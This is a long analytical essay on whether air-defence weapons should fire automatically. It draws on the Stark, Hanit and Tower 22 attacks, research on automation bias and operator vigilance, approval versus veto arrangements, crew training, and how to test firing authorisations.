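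No one was in place to use the weapons either. The Phalanx operator had gone to the toilet at 8.50 and was still away. When an officer finally went to take over the weapons console, he found the ship's second-in-command sitting at it and had to ask him to move. The Stark did not fire any weapons, and 37 sailors died.

The rules of engagement would have let the crew defend the ship. They included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack," and the U.S. Naval Institute quotes Sharp's judgment that they were sufficient. But Brindel said that the rules treated Iraqi aircraft as friendly unless they showed hostile intent. Iraqi pilots had flown about 330 similar missions in nine months and hit 40 ships, none of them American warships. The watch had seen many Mirages fly past, so it had some reason to expect this one to do the same.

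The crew lacked a good rule for when to make the gun automatic. Brindel could have ordered them to do so whenever an aircraft that could carry Exocet missiles turned towards the ship within the missile's nominal range of 38 nautical miles. That rule would have applied at 9.05, four minutes before the first hit. It would not have applied three days earlier, when a Mirage came within 39 miles of the destroyer USS Coontz but never turned towards her. Somebody would still have had to notice the turn, and the Stark's automatic tracking equipment was out of order.

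The Phalanx might have missed even in automatic mode, because the missiles arrived near the edge of the arc it could cover, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. A badly connected wire had also sometimes made the gun fail one of its tests. The crew had not fired it since 22 March, and some wrongly believed they could practise only in approved gunnery areas. An order to use automatic mode that night would therefore have been an untested authorisation.

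The captain, Brindel, also believed that the ship was at readiness Condition III Yellow, while the officers on watch believed that it was at Condition III White. The weapons console was not set up for use. The confusion resembled the misunderstood "ready" order before a Patriot battery shot down an American jet in 2003, but here it left weapons idle.

Alarms that go off too easily can also contribute to a missed attack. The sailor watching for enemy radar signals had silenced his missile alarm because it sounded so often that it distracted him from other work. It is unclear whether his equipment detected the Exocets, but if it did, the warning would have appeared only on his screen.

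The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quotes the Navy's finding that the Stark's combat system could have defended the ship "if properly employed". Censors have blacked out nearly all of Sharp's opinions in the public copy of his report, so outsiders can't tell how much of that defence he expected from the gun rather than from the ship's missiles or chaff.

### INS Hanit, 2006

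The case for automatic fire is stronger for the Israeli warship Hanit, because her crew had very little warning. On 14 July 2006, two days into the war in Lebanon, Hezbollah fired a radar-guided C-802 missile at her off Beirut, killing four sailors. The ship carried Barak missiles, which could have intercepted it. A committee under Brigadier General Nir Maor found that an officer had switched Barak off an hour earlier without telling the captain, according to The Jerusalem Post. The newspaper called him a senior officer, but Katz's later *Halutz wont oust Navy officers* described him as a low-ranking electronics officer. The navy removed him from his post and barred him from serving on ships.

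He had been acting on the navy's view of the threat. The navy's first inquiry, which Globes (2006) reported within a week of the attack, found that the missile ships' systems were on standby because nobody had defined anti-ship missiles as a threat. Kessner (2006), in *Committee*, explained that the usual estimate put the danger zone at six kilometres from the shore, just beyond the range of a Russian-built anti-tank missile. The Hanit was reportedly 14 to 16 kilometres out.

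Military intelligence said it had told the navy in 2003 about Hezbollah's anti-ship missiles. On the morning of the attack, one officer raised the possibility again, and senior officers called it "imaginary and groundless". A decision to keep a weapon off can therefore be as outdated as a permission to fire. It may also be harder to catch, because officers usually have to justify using automatic mode but may never have to explain leaving a weapon on standby.

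According to Globes, the operators had about 20 seconds to realise that a missile was coming. If the missile flew at about 300 metres a second, it took about 53 seconds to cover 16 kilometres, so more than half of the flight had passed before those 20 seconds began. A crew that expected an attack might have responded in time, but the operators did not believe that such a missile existed in Lebanon, and would have had to recognise it, switch on Barak and fire.

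The navy's commander, David Ben-Bashat, argued that nobody could have prevented the hit even if all the Hanit's equipment had been working. Two other Israeli ships had detected the missile and mistaken it for Israeli jets returning from Lebanon. His argument is good if a person has to recognise a missile before the ship fires, but much weaker in automatic mode, where a track only has to meet the computer's criteria.

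However, the mistake also shows how dangerous automatic mode might have been. If people on two ships mistook a missile for a returning jet, a computer might have made the opposite error and fired on a jet. One of Kessner's unnamed sources, citing the Israeli aircraft overhead, said he could understand why the captain "didn't keep the systems on full auto".

He also described how hard it was to keep the crew ready. The Hanit had a crew of about 55, and usually only the captain and his deputy on such a ship were career officers. The whole crew could not stay at battle stations for days. A captain would be most tempted to use automatic mode when his crew needed sleep, which is also when they would be least able to notice that the ship was about to fire on friendly forces.

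According to Greenberg's *Ship crew didn't realize missile threat*, one of the main radars also had a fault that the crew had not reported to the captain. The radar still worked, so the fault's contribution is uncertain, but the captain was evidently making decisions without knowing the state of his own defences.

The chief of staff, Dan Halutz, told commanders to work from strict assumptions when they lacked precise intelligence about an enemy. That is sensible when deciding whether to have a defence running, but risky when deciding what to shoot at. Treating an unknown aircraft as hostile until something shows otherwise is roughly how the Vincennes destroyed an airliner.

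### Tower 22, 2024

Tower 22, a small American outpost in Jordan, had about 350 troops and nothing that could shoot down a drone. On 28 January 2024 an attack drone hit its living quarters, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70.

The explanation changed over the following year. The New York Times' *Mix-Up preceded deadly drone strike in Jordan, U.S. officials say* reported that the base had mistaken the attacking drone for an American one coming home. A few days later, Horton, Nakashima and Oakford's *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected* reported an initial military assessment that the drone had probably flown too low to be detected. The Army's full investigation supported neither explanation.

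The Washington Post (2025) obtained that investigation, although the Army withheld more than half of its 4,500 pages. At 5.30 am the watch team was following an American drone as it came in to land. A minute later the radar showed an unknown object approaching from the south. The team kept its attention and its surveillance camera on the American drone, and nobody assessed the new object. The explosion came at 5.35. Members of the team told investigators that they had seen two objects and judged them to be birds or too far away to matter.

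Tower 22 had only electronic defences against drones, which could disable a drone or disrupt its route. Four months before the attack, Army Central, the headquarters responsible for the region, had refused a request for a system that could shoot drones down. Only one was available, and troops in the United States needed it for training. Army Central had also refused a better radar. The attack is weak evidence against narrow permission to fire, because even with the broadest permission the base would have had no gun or missile to fire at the drone. Automatic jamming might have stopped the attacking drone, but it might also have brought down the American drone that was landing.

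Permission to sound an alarm automatically would have been more useful. Investigators criticised the team for never ordering people to take cover, although it had about four minutes to do so. A commander can reasonably set looser criteria for an alarm than for any weapon, because a false alarm only disturbs people's sleep, while a mistaken shot may kill a pilot. But if the criteria are too loose, somebody will turn off the sound, as the sailor on the Stark did.

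The night crew also had an enlisted leader in charge instead of an officer, and it "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions", according to the investigation. The Army later assigned more leaders to the base and cut the night shift from twelve hours to eight.

The attackers may have known when the American drone would land and timed their own to arrive with it. An enemy can do the same against any defence that stops firing whenever a friendly aircraft approaches. The pause protects the friendly aircraft, but if it happens at the same hour every morning, the enemy can predict when the defence will not fire.

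### Comparing the deaths

The three attacks killed 44 people. The mistaken shootdowns in Iraq, the Persian Gulf and the Red Sea killed 293, of whom 290 were aboard Iran Air Flight 655. Excluding that flight, the attacks killed more people than the shootdowns, 44 compared with three. Because the comparison depends so heavily on one event, it can't show which error is worse in general.

A lack of automatic fire also does not explain all 44 deaths. Automatic mode might have saved the Stark's 37 sailors if the gun had worked and the missiles had been within its arc. It might have saved the four on the Hanit, but it would have put Israeli pilots at some risk. It could not have shot down the drone at Tower 22.

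The record lacks a comparison with the days when crews left their weapons out of automatic mode and nothing happened. The 330 Iraqi missions before the attack on the Stark provide a partial one. American ships watched these aircraft for nine months, and no Iraqi pilot had hit an American warship before that attack. If the other ships also kept their guns out of automatic mode, as Brindel said he did, the practice seemed to do no harm for most of a year, then contributed to one disaster. Nobody can say how many friendly aircraft the same ships would have shot down if they had used automatic mode throughout. There might have been none if the criteria for firing had been narrow enough.

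### What interceptions can prove

The Gravely's successful use of its Phalanx gun in the Red Sea in January 2024 shows what might have happened aboard the Stark if its Phalanx had been working and its crew had been ready to use it. The engagement is good evidence for keeping the last layer of defence ready, but not for using automatic mode, since the gun's mode is unknown. It is also weak evidence of reliability, because even a gun that failed half the time would have had an even chance of succeeding in a single engagement.

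The Spruance has a longer record, with sixteen targets destroyed in one deployment. Even if the ship hit everything it fired at, that would not rule out a 17% miss rate, because a defence with that rate would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of destroying sixteen targets in a row. The total also combines drones and missiles, which hides the engagements most relevant to automatic fire.

Interception counts also omit the friendly aircraft that a ship correctly left alone. A ship that destroys sixteen attackers while 20 friendly aircraft pass safely has shown much less restraint than one that does so while 5,000 pass. The Gettysburg mistakenly fired at American jets in the same campaign, but without a count of friendly flights near the ships, nobody can turn that loss into a rate that another captain could use.

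Iron Dome raises a different problem. It deliberately lets many rockets fall because its computer predicts that they will land harmlessly, and a success rate based on engagements leaves out the failures to fire when that prediction is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an enemy fires 1,000 rockets and 300 are heading for places that Iron Dome protects. The computer correctly identifies 290 of these, and the system destroys 261. That is 90% of the rockets engaged but 87% of the dangerous ones, because the system did not fire at the ten that the computer missed.

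Predicting where an object will land also helps to protect aircraft, because a plane in normal flight is not on course to hit the ground. This distinguishes rockets from aircraft better than speed or height alone, but it still depends on the computer tracking the object correctly. In 2003, Patriot mistook an American aircraft for a ballistic missile even though it was not flying like one.

### Who was in control

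Outsiders disagree about how much control people have over Iron Dome and Phalanx, according to Bode and Watts's study of air defence systems. Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, wrote in 2012 that human involvement in such weapons, where it existed at all, amounted to accepting or overriding the computer's plan within seconds. But in 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, thought both systems seemed to remain under meaningful human control because they worked within tight limits, targeted munitions and could be overridden by a person.

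Official British statements leave unclear what human authorisation of Phalanx involves. In 2014 Lord Astor, a defence minister, told Parliament that a human had to authorise weapons release even for Phalanx. Military doctrine describes an automatic mode in which Phalanx can destroy incoming rockets within very limited parameters. Both can be true if "authorise" means switching on the automatic mode, but many people who heard Lord Astor would have assumed that a person approved each burst.

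To get beyond such statements, Bode and Watts compiled their catalogue of 28 systems, drawing some of the technical information from two larger datasets. One, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, covered 56 air defence systems. In the other, Heather Roff coded 284 weapons for 18 capabilities, such as choosing targets or controlling fire. Bode and Watts mainly wrote descriptions instead of assigning codes, to trace how each system's automated features had developed. They then examined four systems that had shot down the wrong aircraft. Besides Patriot and the system on the Vincennes, they studied those that shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020.

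Bode and Watts argue that the shift to passive supervision has left operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". An operator with little to do for hours must suddenly understand what the computer is doing, decide whether it is wrong and stop it in time. They call this control meaningless because the operator can't deliberate at the moment of firing, and because years of small changes have reduced what people expect an operator to do. They worry that governments have come to accept this reduced role without debating it.

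The history is persuasive, and it fits what Hawley saw in Patriot crews. The catalogue is weaker evidence about how people use these weapons. A description of Phalanx can show that it has an automatic mode, but not how many hours a year a particular navy uses that mode or what the crew does during those hours. The descriptions also depend more on the researchers' judgement than codes do, which makes it harder for others to repeat the work and check whether they find the same reduction in the operator's role.

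The choice of detailed cases matters more, because all four were failures in which a defence hit an aircraft it should have spared. Showing that passive supervision causes such failures would also require cases in which passive supervisors stopped a mistake and cases in which busy, active crews made one. The Vincennes arguably belongs to the second group, because her captain ordered the shot himself. The missed attacks on the Stark and the Hanit complicate the argument further, because the machines had too little permission to act. More human control at the moment of firing would have helped only if the humans had been paying attention.

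The evidence offered for automation has a similar gap. Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then director of the US Missile Defense Agency, said in 2019 that the speeds involved left "no other answer" than to use artificial intelligence. Speed partly explains what happened to the Hanit, but it explains little about the Stark, whose crew had ten minutes, or Tower 22, where the radar showed the attacker for four minutes.

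### Drones in a shared sky

Small drones have brought the same choices to many more places, often in skies shared with friendly drones and light aircraft. Older defences can fail to stop small drones. Bode and Watts cite media reports from Libya that Russian-made Pantsir systems struggled to intercept them and that some of the systems were destroyed.

Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone is meant to find and destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that requiring this approval during a mass attack can lead to more deaths than letting such a system fire under rules set beforehand. The argument is plausible, but the article gives no count of drones missed while operators were deciding, or of friendly drones hit by mistake, so it does not show how often firing without individual approval would be the better choice.

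The same article describes Avengers, Ukrainian software that can pick out up to 12,000 enemy targets a week from drone and camera footage. It supports attacks but does not fire anything itself. People still check the targets, though there is a worry that tired analysts will approve whatever the computer suggests. But a unit looking for targets to attack can usually wait for a better look, while a defender cannot put off an incoming drone. Evidence from Avengers is therefore a poor guide to automatic defence, as is evidence from Ukraine's strike drones, which cost as little as $400 each.

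Bases in the United States face a different threat. Vincent reports a surge of unauthorised drones over them, some reportedly in coordinated swarms, and the Pentagon now wants officials to record delays in using counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". Many of the fears are about spying, so a missed drone may expose some secrets, which is serious but less so than a missile hitting a crew's sleeping quarters.

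An example with invented numbers shows how much this changes the decision. Suppose an interceptor in automatic mode stops every attack drone but wrongly engages 1% of friendly aircraft, while one that needs approval misses 10% of attack drones and wrongly engages 0.1% of friendly aircraft. With 100 attack drones and 1,000 friendly drones, automatic mode stops ten more attackers and destroys nine more friendly drones. Most commanders would accept that because the friendly drones are uncrewed.

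If the same interceptor were beside an American airfield, with one hostile drone expected and 1,000 light aircraft passing, automatic mode would still cause nine more wrong engagements but would stop only 0.1 more attackers on average. To justify using it, a commander would have to consider a missed drone 90 times as bad as shooting at an occupied light aircraft, which is very hard to defend if the drone was sent to take photographs.

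## Experiments on whether a supervisor can stop a wrong engagement

A commander beside that airfield might still choose automatic mode if he trusted an operator with a stop switch to save most of the light aircraft. Every human-on-the-loop weapon depends on the same trust. Researchers have partly tested whether it is justified, but mostly on civilians, students and pilots, and much less on working air-defence crews.

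### People who mostly watch

The longer people watch for a rare signal, the more often they miss it. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer tick round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed roughly one jump in six in the first half-hour and one in four in the second. The jumps came every few minutes, whereas an air-defence crew may wait months for a real attack. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre after the 2003 war, described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" in an email that Hawley quotes.

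Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that people may favour the system's suggestion even when other information contradicts it, and may do nothing because the system has raised no alarm.

Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, describe two further problems, the loss of situation awareness and the loss of practised skill. Situation awareness means noticing what is around you, understanding it and foreseeing what it will do next. An operator who has it might see a track leave an airport, recognise a scheduled flight and expect it to turn inland within a minute. Operators who only watch tend to lose this awareness, and they get little practice at running the system by hand. Hawley reports considerable evidence that they notice trouble later and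 take longer to step in. He does not give the length of the delay, which matters a great deal when a crew has only seven seconds.

Experience does not reliably protect people from automation bias either. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation had not flagged. Among radiologists reading mammograms, however, the less experienced were more likely to follow an AI's recommendation.

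People can become worse at supervising a machine as it becomes more reliable. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, cite research in which people checked the underlying information less carefully when automation offered them a decision. The research also found that the automation's rare failures did more harm when it was more reliable.

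A more reliable weapon can still be safer even if its supervisors grow complacent. If engineers cut a weapon's wrong engagements from ten a year to one, and its complacent supervisors stop only 10% of them instead of 50%, the number that get through still falls from five a year to 0.9. But the supervisors now prevent only about one wrong engagement every ten years, so a commander who still thinks of them as the main safeguard is mistaken.

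### Experiments in identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to say whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy's, judging by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds for each.

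In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice, and could then keep their answer or change it. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. They decided at random whether the advice was right.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course might produce operators who trust the machine too much.

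Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. They report that only 25 of the original 9,000 participants had answered the quiz questions about AI correctly. The earlier study's findings about the most knowledgeable participants may therefore rest on few people who knew much about how AI works, although the study also measured familiarity and experience.

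The cadets changed their answers less often than the public did. The rates are 14% and 23% in the paper's summary tables but 6.5% and 11.6% in its text, and the gap is large either way. Cadets also responded more to how well tested the adviser was, switching 8.5% of the time for a well-tested one and 4.6% for one still in testing. The public switched at almost the same rate for both, 11.7% and 11.4%.

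To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves. Members of the public followed wrong advice from the AI in 9% of 1,592 trials. That total seems to include trials in which the advice was right, so they probably followed more than 9% of the wrong advice.

The study concludes that military education and exposure to AI can help people use it sensibly, but acknowledges that it has not proved this. A simpler possible explanation is that the cadets switched less because they were better at recognising aircraft. In the practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing hidden, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. This explanation would also be encouraging, but it would support a different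 course of training.

None of these percentages applies directly to an automatic weapon. The cadets typically finished in 12 minutes, which is too short for attention to decline much. The advice was wrong about half the time, which probably put participants on their guard, whereas most Patriot crews in the 2003 war probably never saw the kind of error they were supposed to catch. Participants also formed their own opinion before they saw the advice, while an operator watching an automatic weapon usually sees the computer's label first. These conditions probably make supervisors look better than they would be on a long watch. The low stakes might make them look worse. The cadets' reward was 0.1% of the points in a course, and people may try harder when lives depend on it, but fear can also spoil a crew's judgement.

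Studies of working professionals avoid some of these problems. In 2026 USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, reported that aviators complied more with automation when their mental workload was higher. This is a problem for air defence because operators are busiest during a raid, when the weapon is also most likely to fire. The laboratory also found that aviators' stated trust in automation was not enough to predict how they would use it. If a commander asks his crew whether they would question the computer, they may therefore answer sincerely and still be wrong.

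PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* reports a more hopeful result. Experienced fighter pilots monitored four simulated drones for errors, and one unreliable drone did not significantly reduce their trust in the others. The pilots could evidently judge each machine separately, which is useful if the machines fail independently. But if all four run the same software, a fault in one is a good reason to distrust the rest.

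Adding a person to a good machine does not always improve the result. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions and found that their performance did not improve on average. The radiologists had years of training, and reading scans is calmer work than air defence.

### Approving a shot and vetoing one

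Hawley and colleagues' 2005 report reproduces the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation. At level five, the system acts only if the operator approves. At level six, the operator has a limited time to veto an action, and the system goes ahead if the operator does nothing. These levels are much like Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes, respectively.

In an invented example, ten missiles and four friendly aircraft meet a weapon's firing criteria. The operator is distracted or too slow to respond in 20% of cases. In the rest, he stops half of the wrong engagements and mistakenly stops 5% of the right ones.

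| Arrangement | Missiles engaged, out of 10 | Friendly aircraft engaged, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator must approve | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| Operator may veto | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| Operator may veto, but objects half as often | 9.8 | 3.2 |

In the first two rows the operator is equally alert and equally good at recognising aircraft. With a veto instead of approval, the system engages two more missiles and 0.8 more friendly aircraft, only because it now fires when the operator doesn't respond. Whether this is better depends on how the harm from missing a missile compares with the harm from engaging a friendly aircraft, as in any choice about automatic mode.

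The third row covers the possibility that a veto also changes how the operator behaves. Psychological research cited by Kahn and colleagues gives some reason to expect this, because people blamed harmful inaction less than harmful action even when the results were the same. An operator who approves a wrong shot has pressed the button that caused it. If he fails to veto a wrong shot, he can say that the computer fired. But if he vetoes a correct shot and the incoming missile hits the ship, his own action let it through, so he may well hesitate to veto.

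To test this, researchers would have to give operators the same tracks and the same amount of time under both approval and veto, and count both kinds of error. The aircraft-identification surveys can't answer this question because participants always had to confirm or change their answer and nothing happened by default, which is closer to approval than to veto.

Approval can also become a formality. In their 2006 report on training, Hawley and colleagues use the term "positive human control" only for firing decisions that people reach by conscious thought, which rules out just accepting the system's recommendation. By this standard, an operator who habitually approves every recommendation has no more control than one who forgets to veto.

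Some weapons leave too little time for either arrangement. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, name point defence, the close protection of a ship or site, as a case in which live supervision may not be feasible. Their six dimensions of human control include enough time to decide, and enough understanding of both the situation and the system. When there is too little time, people have to exercise control through the limits they set in advance. A supervisor can still turn the weapon off after a wrong engagement, which may save the next aircraft.

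### Why supervising takes more skill

Hawley argues that an automatic weapon often needs a more skilled operator than a manual one. The computer handles the routine engagements and leaves operators the unusual and ambiguous ones, which are the hardest. To recognise that the computer is wrong, operators have to understand how it classifies tracks and what could mislead it. They also have more status indicators to watch and fewer easy engagements to learn from. Buyers often assume that a less skilled crew can run a more capable machine.

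In *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, Hawley and Mares (2007) describe a "Catch-22" of supervisory control. Designers automate a job because the machine does it better than people, then rely on people to notice when the machine does it badly.

Armies tend to spend less on operators just when they need more skill. According to Hawley, the US Army reduced the experience level and training of Patriot crews after the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley and colleagues estimated in 2006 that an officer could qualify to control Patriot engagements after about eight months, and an enlisted assistant after about nine. More than half of the enlisted soldiers' initial course covered maintenance.

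An Israeli Patriot officer needed at least 31 months of training and unit service to qualify. American air-traffic controllers who handle flights between airports needed 28 to 40 months. According to research cited in the same report, basic expertise in any complex job takes about 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work.

These comparisons support Hawley's case but do not prove it, because they measure how long people prepared, not the mistakes they made afterwards. His team did not claim that Israel had found the right length of training. Shorter training might be enough for a crew that only faces ballistic missiles in empty airspace.

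Hawley's record of prediction is probably stronger evidence. In 1992 he drafted a paper warning the Army about its use of automation in air defence. After the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003, a senior technical specialist on the Army's inquiry told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened". But Hawley thinks his field is good at predicting the kinds of error people will make and very weak at predicting when and how often. A commander in 1992 could have learned from the paper that crews would trust the system too much, but not how many aircraft would be lost as a result.

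### Better training and its limits

Hawley and Mares propose that crews first practise ordinary air battles until they have mastered the basics, and then face ambiguous ones containing surprises. After each exercise, an instructor with recent experience of the job would explain why each decision was right or wrong. A scenario loses its training value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees recognise it and start playing to win. A crew that trained twice a week would therefore need about 35 scenarios a year.

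Operators also need to know where the automation is weak. Hawley and colleagues want engineers to test systems until they find the conditions that cause failures, and crews to train in those conditions. Operators could then trust the system in some situations and check it more closely in others. In a later essay, Hawley adds that developers should try out designs with skilled operators while the designs can still be changed, because most of the important choices are fixed before the usual formal tests.

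This has proved hard to carry out. From autumn 2005 to summer 2006, a Patriot unit prepared to test new software meant to correct many of the problems of 2003. Hawley and Mares report that the unit completed its training events, but its soldiers and crews failed to meet their performance objectives. A headquarters that counted only completed events would have thought the unit was ready. Experts the team interviewed described the basic certification for Patriot crews as little more than a learner's permit.

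Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had made real improvements by accepting that the system could be wrong, increasing oversight of firing decisions and teaching trainees to question how the computer had classified a track. But it had not lengthened training substantially, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In tests of new software, errors like those of 2003 still occurred, particularly when events departed from the script.

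People perform badly alone, which is part of the case for keeping an imperfect machine or an imperfect supervisor. Even with a clear view and no time pressure, the cadets misidentified 23% of the aircraft during practice. Rejecting a machine that is right, the opposite of automation bias, can also kill. Kahn and colleagues give the Vincennes as an example, because its crew overrode correct information from Aegis. A supervisor who has learned only to distrust the computer might repeat that mistake, or veto the interception of a real missile.

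People can also work with imperfect automation if they are warned what kinds of error to expect and why, according to research cited by Hawley and colleagues. The same research found that an aid was worse than none if it was right less than 75% of the time. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, reports that earlier reviews put the threshold at 70%, but questions whether an average from such varied studies applies to identifying vehicles on a battlefield.

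A weapon can be near this threshold even if its error rate seems very low. In the earlier example, where a rule wrongly matched one friendly flight in 10,000, only 71% of the signals to fire would be correct in the busy sky. The comparison is loose because the laboratory studies may measure reliability differently, but an operator in that sky would have good reason to question every alarm.

Displays and alerts may also help. Kahn and colleagues cite evidence that the best designs make people check the machine's answer for themselves, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. USAARL suggests prompts that take account of the operator's workload. A counter-drone screen could give a quiet early warning when a track begins to meet the firing criteria, then a louder one a few seconds before the gun fires, naming the criterion that was only just met. This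 could direct the operator's attention to the doubtful tracks, but only if he has a few seconds to respond and the alert does not sound so often that he silences it, as a sailor did on the Stark.

Hawley warns against expecting a poorly prepared person to make a weapon that fires automatically safe. He does not oppose automatic fire, and he accepts that a mass missile attack could overwhelm operators who insist on supervising too closely.

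### Noticing that the permission is wrong

A supervisor can be good at stopping wrong shots and still fail to notice that the authorisation no longer fits the circumstances. The operator of the invented coastal gun might stop it from firing at a student pilot three days in a row. Each veto would work, but the pilots would remain in danger until somebody changed the criteria. When the enemy introduced a faster drone that the criteria did not cover, the gun would not try to fire, so the operator would have nothing to veto.

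Hawley (1994), in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*, separated two jobs. During a battle, operators would monitor the system and intervene, in what he called a "Monitor-Intervene" cycle. Over several battles, planners at an operations centre would look for kinds of attack that the system handled badly, then revise its rules during a lull. He called this slower process a "Learn-Teach" cycle.

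Hawley's division makes sense because the jobs need different information. An operator needs a few seconds of information about one track to stop a wrong shot. Noticing that a permission has gone out of date requires comparing events across many shifts, including near misses and attackers that the weapon ignored. An operator who works four nights and then goes on leave may never see the pattern, however alert he is.

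The aircraft-identification experiments tested only the operator's job. The guide to wings and tails stayed correct throughout, so participants had no reason to doubt it. To test the planners' job, researchers could make the guide out of date halfway through, perhaps by having a friendly air force in the scenario buy an aircraft with a tail shape that the guide lists as hostile. They would then record how many mistakes occurred before anyone questioned the guide, and whether that person could get it changed.

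Hawley's team was building a simulator that researchers might have used to study whether a supervisor can stop a wrong engagement. It would have let operators divide the firing rules between themselves and the computer, adjust the rules during a battle and develop new ones afterwards. The team planned to finish the full version by April 1994, but the contract ended early for lack of funds.

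## Testing an authorisation before it is used

Researchers could have used Hawley's simulator to test firing rules and supervisors together, but armed forces more often test the weapon by itself. A weapon test might show that a gun can hit a drone at 1,500 metres, but not whether it will fire on student pilots near a particular base. That risk depends on the speeds and heights an officer has entered, the traffic from the local airfield and whether the operator is alert at four in the morning.

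The Phalanx on the Jarrett may have been working as designed when its rounds hit the Missouri. Testers could have found that danger beforehand only by trying automatic mode with another ship and a chaff cloud in range.

Testing an authorisation means trying the exact settings, in the current software, against the traffic where the weapon will operate, with a crew like the one that will be on watch. Testers have to count missed threats as well as wrong engagements, because a gun that never fires would pass any test that counted only wrong engagements.

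### What the Pentagon requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous verification, which checks that engineers built the system to its specification, and validation, which checks that it does what its users need. Testers must then try the system in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for unanticipated behaviour. Supervised defensive weapons must also meet these requirements, although most are exempt from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need.

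After the first round of operational testing, testers must still check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features, and the service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for more tests. A new air route past a base could therefore be a reason to re-test a gun even if its software has not changed.

The directive sets no maximum error rate but calls for "sufficient confidence" that failures are rare and limited in their effects. It defines this as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission. The definition specifically excludes minimising the risk by never firing.

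It is less clear whether anyone has to test a particular authorisation. Commanders must use weapons in a manner consistent with their testing. Each new or revised "operating state" also needs further tests, as directed by the Pentagon's operational test office. The directive defines an operating state as a variable or vector that reflects the system's status. A new speed limit in a gun's settings could arguably create a new operating state, but officials probably mean broader modes, since crews change settings too often for a test office to test each change.

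The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems, gives more detailed guidance. It tells testers to measure whether users can predict what a system will do, including outside the conditions it was built for, and whether they can react in time to prevent harm. The Department's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) adds that test results should inform the plan for how troops will use a system. For a standing authorisation, this would mean using test results to set the limits of the permission, not just to confirm limits a commander had already chosen.

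Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in 2024. It also covers a system's whole life, including testing. Like the American documents, it is about systems, so a British officer would still have to work out how to test the settings for one gun on one base.

### Checking the rules without firing

The easiest test is to check the rules against each other. A program that traced every route from a radar track to a decision to fire would catch combinations like the two invented Aegis statements that together permitted firing at an airliner. It could also find cases that no rule covers, such as a drone flying slightly too fast.

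The most thorough version is formal verification, in which engineers describe the system mathematically and try to prove that it can never do certain things, such as fire into a helicopter corridor. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that this method aims to examine every possible state of the system instead of a sample. But it becomes expensive for large systems and may not suit those that interact with their surroundings in complicated ways. The proof also applies only to the mathematical description, so the gun can still fire into the real corridor if the corridor moved last week and nobody updated the map.

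Analysts can also look for dangerous combinations using system-theoretic process analysis. For each command, they ask what would happen if nobody gave it, if somebody gave it at the wrong moment, or if it lasted too long, and whether giving it at all could cause harm. For a gun's command to fire, these questions cover missed attacks as well as mistaken shots.

The guidebook describes a team that used this method on an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, a type of learned software. The aircraft had already gone through its mandatory safety reviews, but the team found 50 more safety-critical issues, including unclear handovers between the human and the software. The team's work led to 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. This is a single case, however, and the quality of the analysis depends heavily on who does it. The method also does not estimate how likely each problem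 is.

Replaying recorded air traffic is a better way to find out whether criteria are too broad. Staff run several weeks of radar tracks through the firing rule and count the friendly aircraft that match it. Testing Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles against recordings of allied jets descending towards their bases might have made the danger to the Tornado obvious before the war.

Replay is limited by what was recorded. A recording made in February may be a poor guide to August, when the flying school is busy, and it leaves out any aircraft the radar missed. It also contains few or no attacks, so testers have to add simulated attackers to find out what the rule would fail to engage. These will be only as realistic as the intelligence they are based on.

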